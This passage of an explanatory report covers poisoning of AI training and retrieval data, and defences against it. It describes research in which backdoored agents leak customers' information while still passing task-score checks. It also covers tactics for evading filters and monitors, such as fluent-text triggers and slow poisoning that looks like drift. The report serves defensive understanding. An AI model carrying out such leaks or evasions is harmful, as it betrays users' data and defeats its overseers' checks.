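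The researchers tried this on simulated customer service tasks and on web browsing tasks. They then showed the student the same hidden instruction and counted how often it leaked the information.

| | Customer service | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records in the training data | 200 of about 4,000 | 1,242 of about 54,000 |
| Leaked information before training | 17% | 41% |
| Leaked information after training | 100% | 91.7% |
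| Completed its task before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Completed its task after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The student models improved greatly at their tasks because most of the records were sound examples of how to do them, and the poisoned records did not prevent that improvement. A developer who checked only the task scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

Automated checks missed many of the poisoned records. In the browsing experiment, one language model assigned each record a goal and another judged whether the record made sense, and more than a thousand poisoned records passed both steps. The researchers then tried four safety filters on the finished data. The best result came from AprielGuard, which caught 69.3 percent of the poisoned browsing records with no false alarms, but it caught only 9.7 percent of the poisoned customer service records. Another filter flagged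 about half of the harmless customer service records because they naturally contain addresses and card details.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that the 372 browsing records AprielGuard missed would still be enough for an attack. This is uncertain because they did not train a student on those records. In a separate experiment, they put poisoned records directly into the browsing data and found that 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, while 454 worked almost every time. The effect rose more sharply for customer service, where 80 poisoned records caused a leak in 1 percent of tasks and 100 caused one in 97 percent.

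The attack also has practical limits. The attacker has to put the hidden instruction where the teacher will find it during data collection, and again where the finished student will find it. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, while many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards results. They expect the behaviour to survive training that rewards completed tasks, since the poisoned agents do complete their tasks. They did not test this, but the reasoning is sound as long as the reward depends only on the result.

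In another test, the researchers tried to remove backdoors from models by fine-tuning them on thousands of clean examples. The backdoors still worked more than 90 percent of the time on customer service tasks and every time on web tasks. An unusually large share of the data these models had learned from, a quarter to a half, was poisoned, so a backdoor learned from a smaller share might fade sooner.

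### Traits without visible evidence

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, passes a trait from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. This makes it harder to catch than poison in an agent's records, where a sufficiently careful reviewer could find the harmful action. In the experiment that Xie and Hu describe, researchers gave a model a liking for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They filtered the data for correct format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on it. The copy developed a liking for owls too. Similar transfers occurred through computer code and written-out reasoning.

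The trait did not pass between the two models when they had started from different base models. A plausible explanation is that a trait slightly changes many of a model's choices, in a pattern that depends on its weights. A model with the same starting weights could pick up the trait by imitating those choices, but the pattern would be noise to a model with different starting weights.

This condition makes the effect an unlikely way to poison a general web crawl, which mixes the output of many models. The condition offers less protection in fine-tuning, because developers often use one version of a model to generate examples for the next, and thousands of outside developers build on the same few open models. An attacker could give a popular open model a harmful trait, have it generate a harmless-looking dataset, and publish the dataset for others who use the model. As Clarke and colleagues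 found with their German-speaking model, a trait may not appear until the developer mixes in clean data of the same kind.

The student models in *Malice in Agentland* learned to leak data even though they were smaller than their teachers and so had different weights. A shared origin between teacher and student matters only when the training text doesn't show the behaviour. Xie and Hu suggest investigating whether hidden traits survive several rounds of one model teaching another.

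### What labels and separation can do

Labels are most useful for data that a developer generates itself. The developer can record which model wrote each document, keep the original beside every rewritten copy, and limit how much synthetic text goes into the mix. With those records, it can delete every paraphrase of a web page that turns out to contain planted claims, or remove everything an agent recorded from a compromised site. It can also avoid training a model on a dataset written by another model with the same origin.

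A developer has to guess which text from the web was written by AI. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the published remedies for model collapse assume that the developer controls the cycle of generating data and training on it, knows which model generated the data, or has labels for it. Detectors can estimate the share of AI text in a large sample but are less reliable for a single page. Two versions of the detector Pangram disagreed on 4 percent of the 62,370 pages that the Pew Research Center ran through them. Another detector, Binoculars, caught only 15 percent of the AI text in a test by Visokay and colleagues that covered several languages other than English.

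AI authorship is even harder to detect in short passages. Dolezal and colleagues excluded texts under 100 words and say that detection can be impossible in very short ones. Most of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted were well under that length. Watermarks, which a generator can build into its text, are easy to get around, and labels that record a document's origin help only if people attach them and later copies keep them.

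A developer could avoid most AI text by using only pages archived before ChatGPT's release. This would preserve a stock of human writing and reduce the risk of model collapse, but it would leave out everything people have written since and still include old propaganda. Discarding all synthetic data would also be wasteful. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates questions aimed at a model's weaknesses, has a strong labeller supply verified answers, and adds them to the original data. The answers are useful because they have been checked. Labelling a sentence as human or AI-written doesn't replace that check, because paid human commenters can also recommend the wrong product.

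## Finding altered data and undoing its effects

A developer can look for altered data before training, limit how much any one example can influence the model, and examine the finished model for hidden behaviour. Early checks save the most work, because a bad document is quick to delete from a corpus, but the developer may have to retrain a model that has already learned from it.

### Filtering out unusual text

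The NSA advises developers to run anomaly detection before training, using software that finds examples whose statistics differ from the rest. This relies on poisoned examples looking unusual. The gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were unusual, and a filter that measures how improbable a text is would probably catch them, but it would not catch poison written as fluent text, such as a comment about cars.

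Attackers have another reason to make triggers read like ordinary text: models learn such triggers more easily. Boisvert and colleagues compared two 100-token triggers for a web-browsing agent, with 5 percent of its training records poisoned. The trigger made of random-looking codes worked 8.4 percent of the time, compared with 98.2 percent for the one written as ordinary text. A filter for strange text therefore removes mainly the weaker attacks.

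Filters built to recognise harmful content did little better. Boisvert and colleagues tested four of them on web browsing and customer service records that they had poisoned directly. The highest detection rate was 7.8 percent, from a filter that also flagged 51.8 percent of the clean customer service records. In five of the eight tests, the filter flagged a larger share of the clean records than of the poisoned ones, so discarding the flagged records would have increased the proportion of poisoned data.

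The NSA acknowledges that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe exact methods. Filters are still worth running, since developers need them anyway to remove spam and nonsense, but a document that passes them has only weak evidence of being safe.

### Duplicates, comments and earlier snapshots

Deduplication can catch comments repeated word for word, and it takes almost no extra work because developers already remove copies to save computing time. But when Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their test, just as many planted comments survived, probably because each comment was on a different article.

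For web crawls, the NSA suggests checking whether sites agree. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if many websites carry the same pair, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. This is a good defence against someone who has bought a few expired domains. It could backfire against automated commenting, which makes thousands of unrelated sites appear to agree by posting the same claim on all of them.

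Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the article above them. The extraction program would identify the comments before removing the page's HTML code, then drop them or filter them more strictly. WordPress ran 85.2 percent of the pages with comments in their sample, so rules for WordPress alone would cover most cases. The developer would lose some useful discussion, such as programmers correcting each other's code. The method would also miss false text in the article itself, and a developer who has only the extracted text can't use it.

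They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They detected comments on only 3.4 percent of crawled pages, so even discarding every page with comments would remove a small share of a crawl. Giving these pages less weight would not stop attackers willing to create accounts.

Their third proposal is to compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. About two-thirds of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 release were already in the archive, so most pages have an earlier version to compare. But new comments are normal on any active site, so most flagged pages would be harmless. The comparison would also miss any comment already present at the first capture. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these three defences.

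Comparing data over time should work better for Wikipedia, where volunteers review changes. The NSA advises sites like it to copy articles in a random order, which makes it hard to predict when each one will be copied, or to freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. A developer could also check an article's later edit history and leave out any edit that volunteers soon reversed. All of these methods depend on a volunteer noticing that the edit is bad.

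### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another approach limits the effect of poisoned data that gets past the filters. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses the answer that the most models choose. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so an example added by an attacker does not move any of the others and can change only one model's vote.

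In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Ignoring ties, a lead of g votes is therefore certain to withstand this many changes, where "floor" means rounding down:

changes withstood = floor(g/2)

Suppose 50 models classify a picture, and 35 answer "cat", 10 answer "dog" and five answer something else. "Cat" leads "dog" by 25 votes, so 12 poisoned examples could at most narrow the vote to 23 against 22, and "cat" would still win. A thirteenth could put "dog" ahead, 23 to 22.

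Adding or deleting an example counts as one change, but editing one counts as two because the edited version may be assigned to a different part. That would affect both the model that lost the original and the model that received the new version. This vote is therefore safe against only six edits.

The guarantee holds no matter how cleverly the attacker designs the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. The defense reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on two sets of small images. The last column gives the number of changes to the training data that the predictions for at least half of the test images were certain to withstand.

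| Training images | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |

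Language is much harder to learn from a small sample than handwritten digits are. A vote among k models can never withstand more than k/2 poisoned documents, so protection against 250 would take at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting the Dolma 3 mix 500 ways would give each model about 12 billion tokens, the amount Souly and colleagues used to train their smallest model. The developer would have 500 weak models and would need to run them all to answer each question. Giving every model as much text as one large model gets would take 500 times as much text and computing.

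*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a dataset has N examples and a model needs n clean ones to get an answer right, voting can withstand at most roughly N/n poisoned examples. If a model needs most of the text its developer can collect, N/n is close to one and voting provides almost no protection.

The NSA also recommends combining several models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This helps only if the models learned from different data, since models trained on the same poisoned web crawl could all have the same backdoor.

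### Voting over retrieved documents

Voting takes little computation for retrieved documents, because it involves only a handful of passages and no training. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which divides the passages into separate groups and has the model answer the question once from each group. A single false passage can therefore corrupt only one of these answers. In one version, software then counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes a final answer using only the common keywords.

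Most of the tests used ten passages, one of them false. On one set of questions, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69 percent for ordinary retrieval. For 38 percent of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would remain correct whatever the false passage contained. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, from more than 90 percent to about 10 percent. Its main drawback is that the model has to write several answers to each question.

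*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the passages before the model receives them. The software forms many small combinations of passages, represents each combination as a list of numbers, and finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the combinations. The model then receives a summary of the combination at the cluster's centre.

This works only if more than half of the combinations are free of false passages. For example, ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are false, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are false, only 21 are clean. In a test with 20 percent of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time and the system answered 71 percent of questions correctly. The mathematical guarantee limits how far false passages can shift the summary, but the answer can still be wrong.

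Neither method can help when false passages outnumber the useful true ones. PoisonedRAG's five documents could take up all five results in a small search, and Germain's hot dog page had no competing pages. Voting therefore protects answers on well-covered subjects but does little for data voids, where false pages are most likely to be selected.

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that searches for backdoors using only the model's files (*The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on their finding that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

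The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and records its output under 510 settings. Some of this text closely resembles training examples, and in a poisoned model it often includes the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and scores each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.

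Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the output. It does not need to find the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

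The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 themselves. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten. It still found more of the fixed-sentence backdoors than two earlier scanners. The false alarm rate is less certain, because 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13.

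Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and the researchers have tested it only on language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

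The last step also needs a way to measure the change in output. The researchers used one score for repeated text and another for security flaws in code, so other behaviours would need their own scores. This kind of scanner could not find a planted preference for one car maker, because that preference has no trigger.

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and memorisation may be weaker in other cases. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked examples in their own backdoored model, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Their method instead trains a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

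The researchers found that prompts related to the trigger ranked well above chance for every backdoor they tested. The method works without memorised examples or knowledge of the trigger, but it requires a trusted clean model and some prompts that happen to resemble the trigger. The researchers added a few such prompts themselves, though they would expect any large collection to contain some.

Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

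### Gradual drift and abrupt attacks

Operators can also monitor a system while it is in use. *Data drift* is a change over time in the statistical properties of the data a deployed system receives, such as new slang in customers' messages. The NSA says gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant results.

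| Event | What the operator sees | Likely cause under the rule | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data feed switches from miles to kilometres | Abrupt change | Attack | Harmless change |
| An outsider sends a burst of faulty requests | Abrupt change | Attack | Attack |
| An attacker slowly adds false examples | Gradual change | Drift | Attack |
| A model contains a dormant backdoor | No change | None | Attack |

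The first example, a change of units, is on the NSA's list of causes of drift, even though it would alter every value overnight. The rule works for the second example, which is how Pasquini and colleagues began their attack on server repair agents.

A patient attacker can evade checks for abrupt changes by altering data gradually. Suppose an operator investigates whenever the share of messages marked as spam moves by more than five percentage points in a week. An attacker could add false examples that move the share by one point a week, for a total of 30 points in 30 weeks, without triggering an investigation. Comparing each week with a fixed starting point would reveal the shift, but would not show whether an attacker or a real change in people's messages had caused it.

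Mistaking slow poisoning for drift can make the damage worse. The NSA's remedies for drift include regular retraining on the latest data. If an attacker has altered that data, retraining trains the model on the alterations.

An operator can't detect a dormant backdoor from an agent's performance, because a compromised agent does ordinary tasks about as well as a clean one. Even after someone starts using the trigger, the overall failure rate may hardly change. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor always works, the rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points.

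An operator has to check an agent's individual actions to catch a backdoor in use. Boisvert and colleagues found that how reliable these checks were depended heavily on the task. GPT-5 mini, used as the judge, caught every malicious action by their web agents and raised no false alarms. In customer service, the same model caught none of the malicious actions and flagged 89 percent of the harmless ones. Sending a customer's details to another service can be part of the job there, so judging an action requires understanding the whole task.

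A different detector, which compares a model's internal activity with a record of normal behaviour, caught every attack. But it also flagged 97 percent of harmless customer service tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the researchers had set it up with data from somewhat different tasks. Matsuoka cites controlled experiments with better results, in which simple detectors of this general kind detected that a model was about to misbehave, even though they had not been given the trigger.

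### Tracing a bad answer to its source

When a system gives a suspicious answer, its developer can try to find the training examples responsible. A text search such as OlmoTrace is quick but finds only matching wording. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, so in principle they can also find poisoned examples worded differently from the output. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to identify poisoned examples so that the developer can remove their effects.

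Calculating which training documents led to a bad answer takes much more computing than a text search, especially for a corpus of billions of documents. If thousands of comments each contributed a little to a false belief, none may stand out. Tracing also has to start from a bad answer, so it cannot find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Repairing the damage

The right repair depends on whether the false data is still outside the model or has already changed its weights.

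| Repair | Cost | What the developer needs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a stored entry | Very low | Every copy of the entry | High for operational data, but does not change a model's weights |
| Restore an earlier version | Low | A saved version from before the change | High, but loses later legitimate changes |
| Fine-tune the model | Moderate | Clean examples, and ideally knowledge of the bad behaviour | Unpredictable |
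| Use machine unlearning | Usually below retraining | Some of the poisoned examples, or the trigger | Uncertain |
| Retrain from scratch | Very high | A clean corpus | Highest, if no effective poison remains |

An operator who deletes a false document or memory also has to remove copies of it, notes that merged it with other text, and saved calculations based on it, and reverse anything an agent has already done because of it.

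Restoring an earlier version of a model can repair it if the poisoned data was introduced late in training. A developer who finds poison in a fine-tuning dataset can return to the copy saved before fine-tuning. This rarely helps with pre-training, where the poison may be scattered throughout the data. If a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents in random positions, the model will on average reach the first one when training is 0.4 percent complete, so almost every saved copy will have been trained on some of them.

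Fine-tuning on clean examples almost removed some of the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study but left those in Boisvert and colleagues' study largely intact. Adversarial training provokes a model into misbehaving and then corrects it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which this made backdoors harder to detect, but Matsuoka reports that a specialised form of the training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

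Developers may eventually be able to disable a backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Disabling certain internal features suppressed the switch, but the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next. Disabling only the detecting features might therefore leave the backdoor working.

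*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining the model. Ideally, the result would match a model that had never seen them. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues trained models on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, then tried to unlearn the poisoned ones. According to a summary in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), they concluded that unlearning cannot fully clean a poisoned model, because traces of the attack remain in how it represents inputs and makes decisions.

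Unlearning can fail when it uses gradient ascent, a common method that changes the model's weights to make the attacker's chosen answer less likely when the trigger is present. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out that this makes other answers more likely, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label every film review that contains it "positive". After gradient ascent, the classifier might label all of those reviews "negative", including the favourable ones. A test that checks only whether the trigger still produces "positive" would count this as a success, even though the trigger still determines the label.

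Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. In their tests, this reduced such shifts compared with existing methods. But the developer has to know or reconstruct the trigger, perhaps with a scanner, and the method may not work for triggers the model was not trained on.

Developers rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples either. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method for cases where only some of them are known. The method lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41 percent, compared with 5.68 percent for the method it was based on. But neither paper shows that unlearning can clean a large language model poisoned in pre-training. Attackers may also be able to slow unlearning down, since *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data designed to do this.

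Retraining from scratch is the most reliable repair, but it works only if the developer has found enough of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster note that poisoned examples left in the data can teach the model the trigger again. If an attacker had added 500 documents like those in Souly and colleagues' experiment and the developer removed half, the remaining 250 could still be enough.

Repeating all the training for the larger Olmo 3 model would take about 56 days and would not remove the copies of the old model that people had already downloaded.

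## Proving where data came from and that it has not changed

A developer who retrains a model on a cleaned corpus needs to know that the training files are the same ones the cleaning produced. Cryptographic checks, unlike filters, can establish this by comparing the data with an earlier record. They work equally well whether the text is fluent or gibberish.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

Hashes can reveal tampering as well as duplicate documents. SHA-256, a widely used *cryptographic hash* function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a file's hash matches the one recorded last year, the file has not changed since then. But the hash does not show who made the file, and an intruder who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match.

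A *digital signature* ties the hash to a person or organisation. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but that person could be someone who stole the key.

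An *append-only log* is a list that people can add to but can't secretly edit. In a simple version, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the match with the next. The log's keeper could still change an entry and recompute the hashes after it, so outsiders need to save the latest hash from time to time and check that later versions of the log agree with it. If they do agree, the log proves the order of the entries up to that hash and that nobody has since reworded or removed one.

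The NSA recommends that organisations sign an AI dataset when they take it in, have anyone who later changes it sign the new version, and record the changes in a signed, append-only ledger.

### Checking one record in a billion

This kind of check is practical even for datasets too large for people to read. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, covers a whole dataset with a single hash. For a dataset of one billion records, software first hashes every record. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half a billion, and repeats this until only one hash, the *root*, remains. This takes 30 rounds, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion.

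To check one record, a user needs the record, a trusted copy of the root, and one neighbouring hash from each round:

30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

The user hashes the record, joins the result to the first neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. After 30 steps the result should equal the root, but it won't if even one letter of the record has changed. The user doesn't need the other 999,999,999 records. Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the check, so checking a document in the Dolma 3 pool, which holds almost ten billion, would need 34 hashes.

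Building the tree requires hashing the whole dataset once. At a gigabyte per second, one processor core would need about four and a half days to hash the 396 trillion bytes of Common Crawl's August 2026 release, while a thousand cores would need less than seven minutes.

A published root would also clear up some of the confusion over Dolma 3, which different laboratories have used in different forms. Two laboratories could compare roots to check whether their copies are identical. If the roots differ and both copies keep their records in the same order, the laboratories could trace the mismatch down the tree to find which records differ.

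### Images that change after publication

Hashes also stop split-view poisoning, in which users of a dataset download a different image from the one its curator saw. The curator publishes a hash of each image beside its web address, and the download program discards any image whose hash doesn't match.

Of the ten image datasets Carlini and colleagues studied, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes of the images, and most of the popular programs for downloading those two ignored them. LAION-5B had hashes of each image's address and caption, but these could not reveal a change to the image. Six of the ten datasets now have SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the researchers added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

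A strict hash check can discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, with 3.3 million images, and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. They found 2.9 million images still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62 percent of the images still online, although websites had probably only resized or re-saved most of them.

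A *perceptual hash* gives similar fingerprints to images that look alike, so a check that uses one would keep most of the resized pictures. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. COYO-700M uses this kind of hash, which helps detect ordinary changes but won't stop a determined attacker.

The hash also has to be computed before the attack. If COYO-700M's curators had waited until release day to download and hash the images, they could have recorded hashes of an attacker's replacements, because some of the domains had already expired.

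### Changing when Wikipedia takes its snapshots

A hash can't stop frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot program copies it, because the false edit is already in the snapshot when the hash is computed. Changing the timing of the snapshot can help, and Carlini and colleagues estimated by how much.

On the English edition, volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the snapshot program copied the articles in random order over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would be present for only about a tenth of that time:

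share of articles protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90 percent

This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On the English edition, volunteers make about 50 percent of their reversals within five minutes of the bad edit and 90 percent within a day. A one-day wait would cut the share of bad edits that get into the snapshot from 50 to 10 percent. These figures leave out bad edits that nobody ever reversed, so the real protection is weaker, especially for articles with little activity and languages with few moderators. Only trusted moderators' corrections should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove true statements.

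### Pages with no trusted original

When Common Crawl fetches a page for the first time, there is usually no old copy to compare it with, as there was for Conceptual Captions, and no volunteers to review edits, as there are for Wikipedia. A hash taken on arrival would only show whether the page had changed since then, so it would not reveal comments planted earlier. An earlier capture helps only a little because, as Carlini and colleagues note, there is no realistic limit on how much a page may change between visits.

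Without an original to compare against, a developer can instead require many websites to agree, but automated comments or a large enough network of sites can fake that agreement. A rule that required 20 domains to agree would stop an attacker who had bought three, but not the Pravda network, which has 150 sites.

Sites can also agree because they copied the same source, as with the Chinese state-scripted articles that Waight and colleagues traced. A rule that counts domains would treat those copies as independent confirmation. It would also discard true information that only one site has published, such as town council minutes.

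### Content credentials

Another approach is to sign content when it is created, so that a record of its origin exists before a crawler collects it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a specification for this. Its *content credentials* are signed statements, attached to a media file, about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

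Leica released the first consumer camera with content credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's creative software and some image generators now attach them too. But the credentials are optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. Developers can therefore infer almost nothing about an image from a missing credential, and if they kept only images with credentials, they would lose most of the images on the web.

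New rules may increase the use of signed metadata. The European Union requires AI providers to mark generated content from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The accompanying code of practice encourages providers to add information about the content's origin to signed metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, takes signed metadata here to mean C2PA.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that C2PA does not reliably deliver even the limited protection it promises. They tested the specification and the tools that check credentials:

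| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools don't have to check whether a signing certificate has been cancelled | A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon cancelled the certificate in November 2025, but an Adobe tool still called the signature valid |
| Tools disagree | Another approved tool called the same signature invalid, and neither tool mentioned the cancellation |
| A signature can leave out part of the file | The researchers changed the location stored in a Google Pixel photograph, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning |
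| An attacker can replace the timestamp | Checking tools displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original |
| Credentials expire | An Arizona state government image passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it |

Most of these problems have technical fixes, and C2PA and Google have adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Until the rest are adopted, Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. In its 2025 guidance, the NSA recommends using credentials to track media but cautions that they don't establish whether content is "true".

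### Lineage records and proof of training

A developer can keep a similar history for text. A *lineage record* lists each processing step a document went through, with the hash of the text before and after, the program used, and the person or system responsible. The NSA advises saving each lasting change as a new entry with a description, instead of overwriting the old version.

Lineage records also connect a poisoned page with its paraphrases, which hashes alone can't do because every rewritten version has an unrelated hash.

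Few developers publish anything this detailed, and most models on Hugging Face don't come with a list of their training datasets. The NSA says customers should strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data, but such a certificate covers only problems the supplier has found.

A customer may want proof that a developer trained on the data it declared, while the developer wants to keep that data private. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation gave the stated result without revealing its private inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that applies this to training. The developer first publishes *commitments*, values that tie it to a specific dataset and set of finished weights without revealing either. It then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can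 later request tests on the committed data or model.

Such a proof takes far too long to compute for large models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image recognition network much smaller than today's language models. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and each step of a large language model involves far more computation.

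Researchers are therefore trying to prove narrower claims. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning, which usually has far fewer steps than pre-training. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that an answer came from a model trained on approved data, without proving the training process itself.

Liang and colleagues describe a way for a developer to prove how well a finished model performs on a test. The developer commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test passages, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed model got the stated score. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. The researchers timed these operations separately,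 so a complete proof would take longer.

This method could help an auditor look for poisoned data, but it doesn't prove which data the developer used. If the model predicts a suspected document unusually well, it has probably memorised the document, but a poor prediction is only weak evidence that the document wasn't in the training data. The method would also miss a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include its trigger.

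### Recording long agent runs

An agent that works for hours may read thousands of pages and files, and saving the full text again at every step would take a lot of storage. Shah and Kathrotia propose saving a short record each time information moves, such as when the agent reads a page or saves a memory. The record contains hashes of the information, labels for its source, and a pointer to the full text, which the company stores separately. It also includes the hash of the previous record, which makes later edits detectable.

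At 512 bytes per record, the records for a run with 1,000 recorded events take up about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. Shah and Kathrotia built a version whose records averaged 524 bytes. Most kinds of record took 12 to 22 millionths of a second to write.

They tested it on 240 runs and introduced a fault into half of them. The records showed exactly which step caused the fault in 98.3 percent of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7 percent for a log of the agent's tool use alone. They chose kinds of faults that the records were designed to capture, so the success rate on real failures would probably be lower.

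The company still has to keep the full text for as long as it might need to investigate, because a hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine but can't recreate a deleted page. Hashing saves much less space with screenshots, because the agent can't fetch an old screen again. A thousand screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

The software that runs the agent has to write the records, and the agent must not be able to change them. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted line of text that imitated a record of where information came from defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Their design doesn't protect against a company that rewrites its own records. Another system they describe can periodically publish a hash of its log, which would make later rewriting detectable.

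### Valid signatures on malicious software

A signature shows whose key signed the data, but not that the data is true or harmless. Attackers exploited this in June 2026 with Miasma, a *worm*, or malicious program that spreads itself from one system to another.

The attackers used npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, to publish infected versions of 32 packages (reusable pieces of code) belonging to the software company Red Hat. Microsoft (2026) analysed the worm and counted more than 90 infected versions, which stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. Microsoft also confirmed that these versions carried "authentic provenance signatures".

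Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the number of packages and explains that the attack began when a malicious code editor add-on compromised an account with access to Red Hat's code. Red Hat found no infected packages in its products and closed the incident on 17 June.

BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attackers used the account to create temporary branches (side versions of a project's code) and published packages from them. They never touched Red Hat's protected main branch. The build service's signed records correctly identify the project and branch each package came from, including one branch that existed for about a second. Those records are still in a public append-only log.

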